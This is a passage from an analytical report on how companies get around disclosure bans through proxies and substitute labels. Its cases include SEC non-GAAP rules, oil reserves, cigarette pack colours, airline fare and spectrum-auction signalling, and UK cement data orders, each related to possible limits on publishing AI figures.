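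Kolev and colleagues looked at what companies excluded, not how often. They reasoned that a cost that truly won't recur shouldn't lower future profit. Their data cover 104,954 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter) from 1998 to 2004, half of them before the middle of 2001, when companies knew that the SEC was concerned, and half after. They took adjusted earnings from a database of the figures that analysts use, which sometimes differ from those in a company's press release. Their main equation, leaving out the control variables, is

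*F* = 2.44*E* − 0.55*X* + 0.31*XP*

where *F* is operating income over the next four quarters, *E* is adjusted earnings this quarter and *X* is the amount the company excluded. *P* is 0 before the middle of 2001 and 1 after it. Before the SEC stepped in, $1 of excluded costs therefore went with 55 cents less income over the next year. Afterwards it went with 24 cents less, so the excluded costs had become more like genuine one-offs.

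Part of this improvement may have come from companies entering and leaving the data rather than changing what they excluded. When Kolev and colleagues kept only the companies with nearly complete data for the whole period, the change shrank from 31 cents to 7 cents and was no longer statistically significant.

Kolev and colleagues also found 28 companies that had regularly used adjusted earnings before the middle of 2001 and never did afterwards. At these companies, each $1 of excluded costs was associated with $1.71 less income over the next year, so the companies that stopped had been among the worst offenders. A sample of their earlier press releases was also less open than releases from similar companies. Among companies that gave a non-GAAP figure, the researchers could reconcile it to GAAP for 55% of those that later stopped, against 71% of the others.

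### Moving costs to another category

The most relevant result for substitution appears when Kolev and colleagues split the excluded costs into two groups. Special items are costs that the company reports as unusual, such as a restructuring. Other exclusions are everything else that the company leaves out, such as research spending. The table shows how income over the next year differed for each $1 excluded:

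| Type of excluded cost | Before mid-2001 | After mid-2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Special items | $0.56 more | $0.27 more |
| Other exclusions | $1.73 less | $1.07 less |

Special items were followed by higher income, perhaps because closing a factory saves money afterwards. That increase halved after the SEC intervened, while the other exclusions improved. Kolev and colleagues suggest that companies had moved ordinary costs into special items. For example, a company could label routine severance pay as part of a restructuring. A reconciliation would show investors the restructuring charge but not whether every cost in it belonged there. Auditors are also less likely to demand a correction when total profit is right.

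Some evidence supports this explanation. Companies that moved from other exclusions to special items had worse special items afterwards. But the average special item barely changed, from 2.5 cents per share to 2.4 cents, so if companies moved ordinary costs into special items, genuine one-off items must have shrunk by about as much. The study also has no comparison group of companies unaffected by the SEC's actions. The US had a recession in 2001, and companies that restructured in bad times may have gained less from restructuring later.

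A company that moves costs in this way still publishes the same kind of profit figure and changes only how it classifies the costs behind it, so this isn't quite substitution. The evidence on special items suggests that companies can change how they classify what they report when a regulator looks at some categories more closely than others. A rule on AI figures could have the same weakness, as Casper and colleagues argued about narrow rules for counting compute.

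### How staff letters work

SEC staff enforce the conditions mostly by letter. The law requires them to review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. Jo and Yang explain that if the staff object to something, they write to the company, the company replies, and the exchange continues until the staff write that they have no further comments. The SEC publishes the letters no earlier than 20 days after the review ends. Its database files each letter under the date it was written, so piecing together an exchange is tedious for outsiders.

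One such exchange concerned the clothing company Hanesbrands, which had left the costs of buying and integrating other companies out of its adjusted profit. In December 2016 the staff pointed out that Hanesbrands had incurred such costs three years running. The company answered that the costs came from several separate deals and would not continue. According to Audit Analytics, the staff wrote once more before accepting the explanation. They could see that the costs had recurred, but had to rely on the company's account of whether they would continue.

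Between the 2016 guidance and April 2017, the staff released close to 300 such letters to nearly 250 companies, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2017). IAS Plus' *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* lists failure to give the GAAP figure equal prominence as the most frequent complaint, followed by poor explanations of why a measure was useful. Many companies had already changed their presentation without receiving a letter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Early Returns* (2016) reports a survey in which 79 of 100 companies changed how they presented non-GAAP measures in their earnings releases after the guidance.

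Jo and Yang tested whether the letters themselves changed how companies used non-GAAP measures. They collected 5,958 annual and quarterly reports that drew letters between 2004 and 2016, of which 1,615 drew comments about non-GAAP measures. They also compared 604 earnings releases that drew such comments with 674 that did not. Companies that received non-GAAP comments were more likely to stop using the measures than companies that received letters about other matters. Those that kept using the measures moved them away from the headline, removed non-GAAP income statements and wrote more about the measures, but the amounts they excluded from profit didn't change significantly.

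The staff also seem to have reacted more to how companies displayed a measure than to what was in it. They were more likely to comment on companies that had poor GAAP results or displayed their own measures prominently, but no more likely to comment on those that excluded larger amounts or turned a GAAP loss into an adjusted profit. This is possibly because anyone can check the position of a number on a page, while judging whether a cost is ordinary requires knowledge of the business.

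### The cost of removing full income statements

The staff's objection to full non-GAAP income statements comes closest to an outright ban on something companies had been publishing. The companies affected don't seem to have found an equally good replacement. *Securities and Exchange Commission Regulation and Non-GAAP Income Statements* (Gomez, Heflin and Wang, 2023) compared companies that dropped the statements on the staff's instructions with other companies. Afterwards, investors learned less from earnings announcements, analysts' forecasts became less accurate and varied more, and the information gap between investors widened.

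Companies could still publish adjusted earnings with a reconciliation, but a reconciliation of total earnings may not show which line of the income statement each adjustment belongs to. If a company excludes $10 million of staff costs, for example, an analyst forecasting its research budget needs to know how much of that sum was for researchers. A full adjusted income statement would show this.

The companies that chose to publish these statements tended to be more complex and to have more analysts following them, so their investors may have needed the extra detail more than most. Gomez and colleagues also found that after one company received a letter, others in the same industry became more likely to drop their statements. A regulator can therefore change what companies publish without contacting them, but any loss of information also extends to those companies' investors.

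More companies also included non-GAAP measures in their proxy statements, the documents that they send to shareholders before a vote. The share of proxy statements with such measures rose from less than 20% in 2009 to almost 60% in 2016, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC's Renewed Focus on Non-GAAP Measures*. The increase is weak evidence that companies were substituting proxy statements for the places that the staff watched most closely, because most of that period came before the stricter guidance of May 2016 and non-GAAP reporting was growing generally.

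### Anthropic's run-rate revenue

Anthropic, whose S-1 also revealed its spending on compute, uses a measure of its own for revenue. The National Law Review, which describes the measure as non-GAAP, gives the definition from the filing:

run-rate revenue = 13 × usage fees for the past 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, so the formula estimates a year's revenue at the current pace. If customers paid $3 billion for usage in 28 days and $0.5 billion a month for subscriptions, run-rate revenue would be $39 billion plus $6 billion, or $45 billion.

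The figure can be far above the company's revenue in any actual year when the company is growing fast. If monthly revenue rises by 10% every month, the latest month multiplied by 12 is about 1.6 times the total for the past 12 months. Anthropic has grown faster than that, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier.

In the version of the S-1 that Anthropic filed on November 2, 2026, the run-rate figure for October 31 was still blank. The National Law Review warned that the number, once filled in, could confuse investors, because the GAAP statements ended on September 30 and used a different method. The definition reduces this problem by showing investors how Anthropic calculates the figure, but they still can't compare it with the run rate of a company that uses another formula.

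A stated definition also makes it easier to work backwards from a figure. In the example above, dividing $45 billion by 13 gives $3.46 billion, almost exactly the fees for the latest 28 days. For October, which has 31 days, the estimate would be within about 2% of the true fees, however they were split between usage and subscriptions. Anthropic's run rate could therefore be a close proxy for October's revenue before the company reported any GAAP results for that month. This would not be substitution, since no rule barred Anthropic from reporting October's revenue. A regulator that did bar companies from reporting monthly revenue would have to bar run rates too, which work better as proxies the more precisely they are defined.

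### Oil and gas that companies could not report in filings

An oil company can only estimate how much oil it will produce, so it sorts its estimates by how certain they are. Proved reserves are quantities it is reasonably certain it can produce at a profit under existing conditions. Probable reserves are less certain, and possible reserves are less certain still. "Resources" is a broader term that also includes oil and gas that don't qualify as reserves.

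Under rules the SEC introduced in 1978 and 1982, companies could give only proved reserves in their filings. But the SEC's *Modernization of Oil and Gas Reporting* (2009) acknowledges that "numerous oil and gas companies already disclose unproved reserves" on their websites and in press releases. Evolution Petroleum, a producer, had told the SEC the same thing. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that estimates of resources outside the reserve categories also appeared in the same places.

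The companies therefore didn't need a proxy, and readers of the website got the number itself instead of having to estimate it. But the ban meant investors could rely on the number less, because the SEC's definitions and requirements for filings did not apply to a website. Companies might have meant different things by "probable" barrels.

Readers would have learned less from a broad resource total. If a company reported 200 million barrels of proved reserves in its filing and announced 500 million barrels of resources elsewhere, a reader could work out that 300 million barrels were unproved, but not whether most of those were probable reserves or oil the company might never produce.

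### What the SEC allowed in 2008

The SEC changed the rule at the end of 2008, and since January 1, 2010, oil and gas companies have been allowed to include probable and possible reserves in their filings. Those that do must use the SEC's definitions, explain how uncertain the estimates are, and state how much of the reserves is developed and undeveloped. They must also break the estimates down by region in the same detail as proved reserves. Companies judge whether oil is worth producing by using the average of its prices on the first day of each month over 12 months. If a company states that an outside expert prepared or audited its estimates, it must file a report from that expert.

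Most commenters supported the proposal to allow the new figures because it would give investors a fuller picture of a company's prospects. Others, including the producers Devon and Southwestern, opposed it because such uncertain estimates might confuse investors and because companies would calculate them differently. Some, including ExxonMobil, accepted voluntary disclosure but feared lawsuits if the estimates proved wrong. The Italian oil company Eni predicted that once some companies published the figures, investors would press the rest to do so.

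The SEC answered that many companies already published these estimates and that this did not appear to have confused the market. It kept disclosure optional because of the risk of lawsuits. As with EBITDA, existing practice helped persuade the SEC to permit a figure. A company that expects a regulator to reconsider a ban therefore has a reason to keep publishing the figure wherever it legally can.

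But the SEC did not apply the same reasoning to resources outside the reserve categories. Companies published estimates of the quantity or value of these resources on their websites too, but the 2008 rule continued to bar them from filings as too speculative. It made exceptions where foreign or state law required the estimates, and for filings about a merger if the company had already given them to the other party. Without the merger exception, shareholders might have had to judge a deal with less information than the bidder had.

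The rule also dealt with totals that would reveal a restricted figure. Companies generally have to give their reserves for any country that holds at least 15% of their proved reserves, but some governments forbid them to disclose the reserves of a single field. If nearly all of a company's reserves in such a country were in one field, the country's total would reveal the forbidden figure, so the SEC lets the company leave the country out. This protects the figure only if readers can't subtract the other countries' reserves from the worldwide total, as they could with the chip-hours on Meta's model card. The SEC's sample table has a row for "other countries" on a continent, which can hide the figure if the row includes at least one more country.

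### Whether permission displaced the looser figures

It is unclear whether companies published fewer resource estimates on their websites once they could put probable and possible reserves in filings. The SEC's account predates the change, so it can't show whether they did. A company with good probable reserves could now report them under an official definition, which might persuade investors more than a number in a press release. But putting them in a filing would also increase its legal risk, and the rule gave it no reason to remove larger and vaguer estimates from its website.

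The history of non-GAAP measures offers only a rough comparison. Regulation G let companies publish their own profit figures if they reconciled them to GAAP, and after a temporary decline companies published more of these figures than ever. But Regulation G covers websites and press releases as well as filings, so the adjusted profits appeared with a GAAP figure beside them. The oil and gas rule applied only to filings, so an oil company could still announce its total resources elsewhere without following the SEC's reserve definitions.

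## Cigarette packs: colours in place of "light" and tar numbers

The SEC's rules dealt with numbers, but a company can also replace a forbidden label with something that contains no number. When regulators stopped cigarette makers from calling their products "light", the makers named the same cigarettes after the colour of the pack. The evidence of substitution is better here than for redacted contracts or adjusted profits, because researchers have examined the makers' documents, the cigarettes, sales and surveys of smokers.

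### What "light" and the tar numbers told smokers

Laboratories measure tar and nicotine with a machine that smokes every cigarette the same way. Makers sold cigarettes with low readings as "light" or "ultra-light". They often got those readings by putting small holes in the filter, which let in air and dilute the smoke, according to *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*, a paper on a national survey. But many smokers cover the holes with their fingers, and those who switch from regular cigarettes often take bigger puffs or smoke more. If the holes cut the machine's reading from 12 milligrams of tar to 6, a smoker who covers them all may still inhale about 12.

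*Tobacco industry response to a ban on lights descriptors* (Alpert, Carpenter and Connolly, 2017) recounts that the US National Cancer Institute confirmed in 2001 that light cigarettes were no less harmful than others. Many smokers had switched to them instead of quitting. In 2006 a federal court found the makers liable for a long-running fraud in marketing these cigarettes.

### The bans in Europe and the United States

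The European Union's *Directive 2001/37/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) names "low-tar", "light", "ultra-light" and "mild" as terms that may mislead, because how much people inhale also depends on how they smoke. It banned names, trademarks and "figurative or other signs" on packs that suggest one tobacco product is less harmful than another. Member states had to apply the ban by September 30, 2003, according to Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament. Cigarette companies challenged the directive, but the European Court of Justice upheld the EU's power to make such rules, as Marketing Week's *Imperial and BAT lose EU health warning war* (2002) reported.

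The same directive required makers to print the machine's readings for tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide on at least 10% of one side of the pack. These compulsory numbers could stand in for the banned word, since a smoker who knew that "light" had meant about 6 milligrams of tar could still find light cigarettes by looking for a 6. The EU replaced the directive in 2014 and then removed the numbers from packs too.

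In the United States, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 banned the words "light", "mild", "low" and "similar descriptors" from labels and advertising unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an order allowing them. The FDA's *Use of "Light," "Mild," "Low," or Similar Descriptors* (2010) explains that makers had to stop producing packs with these words on June 22, 2010 and stop shipping them a month later. The FDA could seize illegal packs, seek fines or bring criminal charges. CSP Daily News reported that shops could sell their old stock with no time limit.

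The law did not define "similar descriptors". In January 2010 the FDA asked the public what the phrase should mean (*Use of Tobacco Marketing Descriptors to Convey Modified Risk; Request for Comments*). Its guidance that June still gave no definition and did not mention colours.

### How the makers taught the new names

Marlboro and Camel used these names:

| Old name | Marlboro | Camel |
|---|---|---|
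| Mild | Blue | – |
| Light | Gold | Blue |
| Ultra-light | Silver | Silver |

"Blue" replaced "mild" on one brand and "light" on the other, so smokers had to learn what a colour meant for each brand. Philip Morris USA, which makes Marlboro, changed more than 150 packs and put up shop displays that began "In the Future, Ask For...", according to Convenience Store News. A notice on packs of Marlboro Lights, which the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quotes from an FDA letter, read: "Your Marlboro Lights pack is changing. But your cigarette stays the same." It then told smokers to ask for Marlboro in the gold pack. A manual for retailers matched each old name with its new one. In a letter about these materials, the Campaign argued that the colour coding broke the law because it conveyed visually what makers could no longer put in words.

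Cigarette makers in Britain had fewer ways to explain the change. Marketing Week's *Philip Morris sticks with Marlboro* (2003) reported that rivals had to rename their brands with no way to tell consumers. Philip Morris dropped the word "Lights" and relied on its well-known pack. One industry source predicted that people would keep asking for Marlboro Lights for years.

The colours already had some meaning before the bans. *Cigarette package design* quotes an industry document explaining that red packs suggest strong flavour and white packs suggest low tar. When Philip Morris gave people identical Marlboro Ultra Lights in red and blue packs, they found those in red packs harsher, according to *How does increasingly plainer cigarette packaging influence adult smokers’ perceptions*. Smokers could therefore guess that gold was milder than red even if they had missed the notices.

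Makers used new words as well as colours. *The policy implementation playbook* (2026), a review of how the industry responds to new laws, found that they replaced "light" with words such as "smooth", "subtle" and "superfine".

### Whether the colours took over the job

Two of the three researchers behind the 2017 paper had published a study of the first year of the American ban in 2014. They read the retailers' manual and compared the names and filter ventilation (the share of air that the filter holes let in) of 83 varieties of Marlboro, Camel and Newport. They also obtained shop sales data and had a polling company telephone 510 smokers in May and June 2011.

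Only three of the varieties had blue, gold or silver in their names in 2009. A year later 33 did, while the number with "light" or a similar word fell from 35 to none by 2011. This timing is good evidence of substitution, because the makers hardly used these three colours in names until the law banned the old terms.

The cigarettes hardly changed. For 30 Philip Morris varieties, the average difference in ventilation before and after the name change was 3.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Before the ban, colours in names did not reliably indicate ventilation. Marlboro Blue had 13%, while Camel Gold and Camel Silver had 31% and 32%. Afterwards, the colours corresponded to the ventilation levels that had separated mild, light and ultra-light.

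A year after the ban, between 88% and 92% of smokers in each category found it easy to identify their usual brand. When asked for the main colour of their pack, 68% gave the right one, ranging from 52% of ultra-light smokers to 80% of those who smoked regular cigarettes. Some may have had the pack in front of them. Knowing the colour also doesn't prove that smokers think it means low tar, and smokers were not asked about risk in the study.

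Light varieties of the three brands had 34% and 33% of the American market in the first two quarters of 2010. The same products, matched by barcode, had 31% and 30% in the next two. The study treats sales as unchanged. The three-point fall is small, but half a year is too short to tell whether it was part of a longer decline.

Alpert and colleagues later looked at more years and found that cigarettes with a machine reading of 12 milligrams of tar or less held between 50% and 60% of the market from 1998 to 2013, with no detectable change when the ban began. In a government survey of about 70,000 people a year, the share of smokers who smoked light, mild or ultra-light cigarettes averaged 62% before the ban and 56% after it. But the share had already been falling, and after adjusting for that decline, the researchers found that the odds of smoking a light cigarette were only 5% lower once the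 ban began. The margin of error runs from 13% lower to 4% higher, so the ban may have had a moderate effect that the study couldn't detect.

The survey results also depend on what smokers call their cigarettes. Someone who bought the same cigarette throughout might have described it as light in 2009 and regular in 2012. *What do we know about the effects of exposure to 'Low alcohol'*, a review that also covers tobacco labels, describes a study of a national ban in which the share of smokers using "light" cigarettes fell and the share using "regular" ones rose by a similar amount. Those smokers could have switched cigarettes or just started calling the same ones "regular". The market-share figures avoid this problem because they use the machine's readings.

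Alpert and colleagues also found that cigarette consumption per person fell by 6.8% a year from 2007 to 2010 but only 4.3% a year from 2010 to 2014. This is weak evidence that the colours kept people smoking, because the study has no comparison country without a ban, and taxes or incomes could also explain the slower decline.

### What smokers believed about the colours

Earlier bans in other countries had little effect on smokers' beliefs, partly because makers kept the colours that matched the old strengths, according to *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*. In *Shedding 'light' on cigarette pack design*, Mercincavage, Albelda and colleagues (2022) looked for the same beliefs among US smokers years after the US ban. They recruited 240 daily Marlboro smokers (49 Gold, 191 Red). Over five days, participants smoked through a device that recorded their puffs, handed in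 their used filters, and gave breath and urine samples.

The Gold smokers were more likely to believe, wrongly, that their cigarettes had less nicotine and tar than regular ones. They also found the cigarettes weaker and less harsh. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much nicotine they took in or how much their carbon monoxide rose after a cigarette. With only 49 Gold smokers, the study could have missed a small difference.

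It also can't show that the colour caused the belief. Some Gold smokers probably remembered Marlboro Lights, and all of them could taste the cigarette. South Korea banned the misleading words in 2015. *The importance of the belief that "light" cigarettes are smoother*, a South Korean study, concludes that smoother smoke itself makes people think a cigarette is less harmful, and therefore recommends banning filter ventilation as well.

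Colour seems to have some effect of its own. The review *Is Consumer Response to Plain/Standardised Tobacco Packaging Consistent with Framework Convention* describes a Scottish survey in which 10- to 17-year-olds rated a plain red pack as more harmful than a plain green, white or blue one. The packs had no brand design to remind respondents of an old name, and respondents judged them without smoking the cigarettes.

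A pack's colour can give the wrong impression even of machine readings for tar and nicotine. Marlboro Blue's readings were higher than Marlboro Red's in Australia and no lower in the United States.

### How the regulators replied

In June 2010 the FDA told Philip Morris that the notice on Marlboro Lights packs might perpetuate smokers' mistaken beliefs. If only the pack was changing, smokers could conclude that Marlboro in the gold pack had all the qualities they associated with Lights. Research Live's *FDA orders tobacco giant to hand over market research* reports that the agency also demanded the company's research on how consumers saw the brand.

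The FDA then took the position that a cigarette with a changed name was a new product, which needed approval before sale. The makers sued, arguing that the cigarettes were physically the same as the old lights. In 2016 a federal court agreed that only physical changes make a product new. Alpert and colleagues point out that, after the ruling, the FDA could still act directly against misleading labels.

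After the FDA later acted against the terms "natural" and "additive-free" on two brands, the companies made similar substitutions. *A descriptive content analysis of greenwashing tactics used in US cigarette advertisements* (2026) reports that they used "earth-friendly", "simple" and "tobacco and water", with pictures of leaves and farms. *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands* argues that the FDA's agreements with companies inadvertently allowed this.

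Standard (or plain) packaging goes further by removing brand colours and logos from every pack. By 2017, 114 countries had banned misleading terms, but only five had proposed or passed laws for standard packs, according to Alpert and colleagues. The review of standard packaging covers eleven studies of how harmful people thought the cigarettes were or how easy they would be to quit. The results were mixed but leaned towards people seeing cigarettes in standard packs as more harmful.

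The regulator's choice of colour also mattered. In a British experiment with 516 adult smokers and 806 young people, participants thought plain white packs looked less harmful than branded ones, but plain brown packs looked at least as harmful. The experiment also tested brown packs printed with the word "Gold", because a maker that can't use its colours may still be able to print the colours' names. These studies measured reactions to sample packs, so they don't show how much people smoke once every pack is plain.

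Uruguay allows each brand only one variety, a rule that survived an international trade dispute. Smokers there can't compare one variety of Marlboro with another, because only one is sold. A company could still sell a milder-tasting cigarette under another brand name, but it would have to build that brand's reputation from nothing. Alpert and colleagues recommend standard packs and the removal of variety names, but their study didn't test either measure.

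### The makers' defence and what a substitute needs

Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, has said that it used words such as "light" to help consumers tell its products apart. The same defence applies to colours, since smokers need a way to ask for the cigarette they like, and "gold" makes no claim about health. The defence is partly right, because Gold smokers find their cigarettes milder, and even a neutral code such as "Marlboro 2" would have let them find the same product.

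But if smokers can reliably identify the old Lights by a new name, they will also apply to it whatever they believed about Lights. The makers strengthened that link by matching the colours to the old categories and telling customers that the cigarette was unchanged. A new name with no announced connection to the old one would have made the product harder to identify at first, but smokers would have transferred less of their old belief to it.

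So a substitute doesn't have to be a number, as long as the audience has learned which new label replaced which old one. It can even be fairly exact. Philip Morris classed cigarettes with 20% to 30% ventilation as light, so anyone who knew that Gold meant light could guess 25% and be off by a factor of at most 1.25. Ordinary smokers chose between red and gold without knowing these percentages.

An AI developer could do something similar with the names of its models. Suppose it had published benchmark scores of about 60, 70 and 80 for models called Bronze, Silver and Gold, and a regulator then barred it from publishing scores. If the developer released a new Gold model and told customers that the standard hadn't changed, customers would expect a score of about 80. Labels such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" require less explanation to customers, since OpenAI publishes what they mean.

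This inference comes from a case in which the old label was misleading and the bans were meant to end a false belief. A bar on AI figures might aim to keep true information from competitors, who would gain little from a label that gave only a vague impression of quality. AI models also improve much faster than cigarettes do. If next year's Gold model scored 95, customers who still associated the name with 80 would be misled, and the developer would have to teach them the new meaning without publishing the score.

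## Airline fares, auction bids and cement data: signals between competitors

Cigarette makers needed millions of smokers to learn the new names, but a company that wants to coordinate with its competitors needs only a few of their managers to understand its signals, so outsiders can find them much harder to recognise. Competition authorities have tried to stop such signals in American airline fares, American spectrum auctions and the British cement industry. They wanted to keep information from rivals, and a ban on disclosing AI figures would have the same aim if it were meant to slow a race or prevent collusion.

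Collusion depends on information. When two companies keep their prices high, each can gain by quietly undercutting the other, so each will hold back only if it expects the other to notice and respond. In explicit collusion, which is illegal, companies privately agree on what to do. In tacit collusion, they reach a similar result by watching each other's behaviour, which is much harder to prosecute.

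### Fares that nobody could buy yet

American airlines send their fares to a shared database run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. In the early 1990s, a fare could include codes and the dates its sale would start and end. The US Department of Justice believed that airlines used both to negotiate. An airline that wanted to raise a $200 fare to $240 could file the higher fare with a start date two weeks away. It could then let the increase take effect if its rivals filed the same one, or withdraw it without losing customers if they didn't. Codes could link fares on different routes, so an airline could offer to end a discount on one route if a rival ended a discount on another.

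The department sued the company and eight major airlines in December 1992. *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (Miller 2010) recounts that the case ended in settlements that limited how airlines could communicate through the database. The 1994 settlement barred certain uses of dates and codes, but current fares stayed public because customers need them. After the settlement, an airline could still raise a fare and wait to see who followed, but it would now lose customers to cheaper rivals while it waited.

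Miller compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect, and found that prices fell in response to the investigation. This suggests that the airlines had been keeping fares up. It is weaker evidence that banning particular signals would lower fares, because airlines under investigation have good reason to compete harder whatever signals their database lets them send.

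### Market numbers hidden in bids

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio frequencies in different parts of the United States. In the 1990s it sold many licences at once, and bidding stayed open on all of them until nobody wanted to raise any bid. Bidders could see who had bid what, and some used the last few digits of their bids to tell rivals which licences to leave alone, according to *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999).

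Suppose a company wants a rival to stop bidding in market 214. It bids $450,214 for a licence elsewhere that the rival is about to win. From the last three digits, the rival can tell that it is being punished for bidding in market 214. The code adds only $214 to the bid, less than 0.05% of the total. The threat works because all the licences are still open, so the company can keep punishing the rival until it withdraws from market 214.

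In 1997 the FCC announced a $650,000 fine against a bidder, Mercury PCS, for disclosing its bidding strategy through the last digits of its bids. The FCC then changed the auction software to "click-box" bidding, which made bidders choose from nine set increases instead of typing an amount. Three freely chosen digits have 1,000 possible values, enough to give every market its own number, but nine options are too few to identify a market in a single bid. A bidder could still spell out a number over several rounds, since three bids allow 729 combinations, but the rival would have to know to look for a message.

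Click boxes did not stop bidders from retaliating. Cramton and Schwartz point out that a bid's meaning is often clear without any code. If a company outbids a rival in a market where it had shown no interest, right after the rival challenged it somewhere else, the rival can work out the reason. The FCC later hid bidders' identities during auctions, which addresses this problem more directly because a rival that can't see who outbid it doesn't know whom to appease.

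The evidence on how much the signals mattered is mixed. Cramton and Schwartz studied an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and found that only a small fraction of bidders commonly used codes or retaliation. Prices were about the same in markets with and without signals, yet the bidders who used them won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less overall. A reputation for retaliating could explain both findings if it kept rivals away even from markets where these bidders never sent a signal. These bidders might also have been good at picking licences that few others wanted.

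Economists who later compared auctions under the old and new rules found signs that the new rules made tacit collusion harder. But each auction sold different licences to different bidders, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

### Cement volumes in Britain

The British cement rule comes closest to a ban on publishing an AI figure, because it forbids companies to publish a specific number about themselves. After a two-year investigation, the Competition Commission, then one of Britain's competition authorities, concluded in January 2014 that cement producers were coordinating and that customers probably paid more as a result. *The Cement Market Data Order 2016* (2016), issued by the commission's successor, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), restricted data on how much cement each producer made and sold. It took effect in April 2016, after two producers had challenged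 the commission's report and then dropped the case.

The order treats each group of readers differently:

| Who receives the data | When a producer may give out its own volumes |
|---|---|
| The public | Five years after the period the data cover |
| A trade association | Five years after the period |
| Most others | After three months, if the producer takes reasonable steps to keep the data from rivals and associations |
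| Advisers, lenders and possible buyers of the business | At any time, but they may not pass the data on |
| Government bodies, or anyone the law requires it to inform | At any time |

A trade association can get totals sooner, but an independent company has to collect the data, and the totals must be at least three months old. They must also cover at least three producers, so that no producer can subtract its own volume from the total and learn a single rival's.

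The three-month delay was a compromise with other users of the data. According to the Competition Commission's *Provisional decision on remedies* (2013), the government's business department used cement volumes to predict construction output and said that no forecasting model could use data held back for more than a month. Hanson, a producer, said it could accept three months but that six would damage its planning. The commission thought a three-month delay would keep most of the benefits. It also expected restrictions on data to have a fairly small effect on their own. Together with a ban on letters announcing general price increases, they were meant to support a bigger change, the sale of one of Lafarge Tarmac's cement plants to a new competitor. Even if cement prices later fell, it would therefore be hard to tell how much the data rule had contributed.

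### Estimating cement output from carbon emissions

Public emissions figures could also reveal a cement plant's output. Plants in the EU's emissions trading system had to report their carbon dioxide emissions each year, and the European Commission published the figures for every plant about three months after the year ended.

A competitor could estimate a plant's cement output from its carbon dioxide emissions. The main ingredient of cement is clinker, which producers make by heating limestone and other materials, and then grind. The EU used a benchmark of 0.766 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, according to the Competition Commission's *Competition aspects of regulation and government policy*. The commission's *Policy and regulation* reports that, according to British producers, a tonne of clinker makes about 1.1 tonnes of the most basic type of cement. A plant that emitted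 766,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide would therefore appear to have made 1 million tonnes of clinker, enough for about 1.1 million tonnes of this cement.

The benchmark reflects efficient plants, so this method tends to overestimate the output of an ordinary one. If the plant emitted 0.85 tonnes per tonne of clinker, it made only about 900,000 tonnes, and the recovery error is a factor of 1.1. The type of cement and the fuel also affect the estimate. But a competitor who only wants to know whether output is rising doesn't need these conversion rates, as long as they stay the same. If a plant's emissions fall by 10%, its output has probably fallen by about 10%.

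The commission found that the largest producers could use the emissions data as a rough check on other information, though the data were probably not their main source. It considered asking the EU to publish the data later, leave out British cement plants, or combine the plants' figures with each other or with those of other industries. Two producers, Cemex and Hanson, supported the idea, but the officials responsible for the data did not.

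The Competition Commission's *Note of meeting with DG Clima held on 25 June 2013* (2013) records the objections of the European Commission's climate department. Only ten of the roughly 10,000 sites in the system were British cement plants, and the rules had to treat all sites equally. A delay had also caused trouble before, when the first figures came out over about six weeks and some traders got them early and profited in the carbon market. Britain's energy department said in the Competition Commission's *Summary of telephone response hearing* (2013) that the public used the data to compare plants, and that environmental information law would oblige the Environment Agency to release them to anyone who asked.

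In October 2013 the commission provisionally dropped the proposal. It expected only a marginal gain from hiding information that served as a rough check, while changing the law across the EU would be slow and expensive and would deprive the public of useful information. The 2016 order restricted what producers and trade associations could disclose, but it did not cover anything a producer had to report by law.

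The emissions figures were a proxy but not a substitute, because the producers already had to report them for environmental reasons before the order existed. A regulator that barred the disclosure of AI compute figures could face the same problem if an environmental law required data centres to publish their electricity use. The regulator would have to persuade another authority to give up useful data, and it might fail even if the data revealed more than cement emissions did.

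### A membership fee that revealed sales

The order defines the barred data as cement volumes. In September 2020 Hanson sent its trade association, the Mineral Products Association, a subscription payment with an invoice and a payment notice. None of these was volume data, but *Hanson UK* (Thompson, 2020), a letter from a CMA director to the company, declared a breach because the information "could have been a proxy" for the barred data.

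The association calculated its fees from the tonnes that each member delivered. Suppose cement producers shared a budget of £2 million in this way and Hanson paid £500,000. Anyone who knew the budget could work out that Hanson had delivered a quarter of the industry's cement. If the industry had delivered 12 million tonnes, Hanson's share would be 3 million. This calculation would be almost exact, unlike an estimate from emissions. Other cement producers sat on the association's board and could have made the calculation if they had seen Hanson's payment.

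They apparently did not see it. According to Thompson, the association's accounts team kept the information to itself. The CMA accepted that Hanson had made an administrative error and took no formal action. Hanson retrained its staff and appointed one person to handle the payments. The case shows that a regulator can extend a rule about volumes to a sum of money if the volumes can be worked out from it. The order's wording makes this easier, since it says the order should be read in a way that gives effect to the commission's report. Because the payment was a mistake, the case doesn't show that producers were trying to get around the order.

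*Tarmac* (Thompson, 2022) reports another breach, in which the company gave the association the clinker output of one of its sites. The order already counts clinker as cement, so the CMA didn't need to treat the figure as a proxy.

Both breaches came through a trade association, which suggests that the CMA was right to cover these bodies as well as the producers. The CMA's *Cement Market Data Order 2016 and Cement Market Data Remedy Undertakings* (2016) lists promises from three more bodies in 2017 and 2018, including the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The penalties were mild, however. According to Reed Smith's *CMA's review of market remedies finds breaches across several markets*, a law firm's article from around 2020, the CMA could not then fine companies for breaking such orders and had to go to court or embarrass them by publishing letters. The known breaches also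 can't show how often producers shared proxies without being caught.

### Publishing more when price-fixing becomes riskier

Companies that can no longer talk privately may start telling each other more in public. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2016) tested this in *Naughty Firms, Noisy Disclosure*, using data on American listed companies from 1994 to 2012. They looked at the effect of leniency laws passed abroad, which made secret price-fixing riskier. Under these laws, a cartel member that gives the authorities important evidence can escape punishment, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

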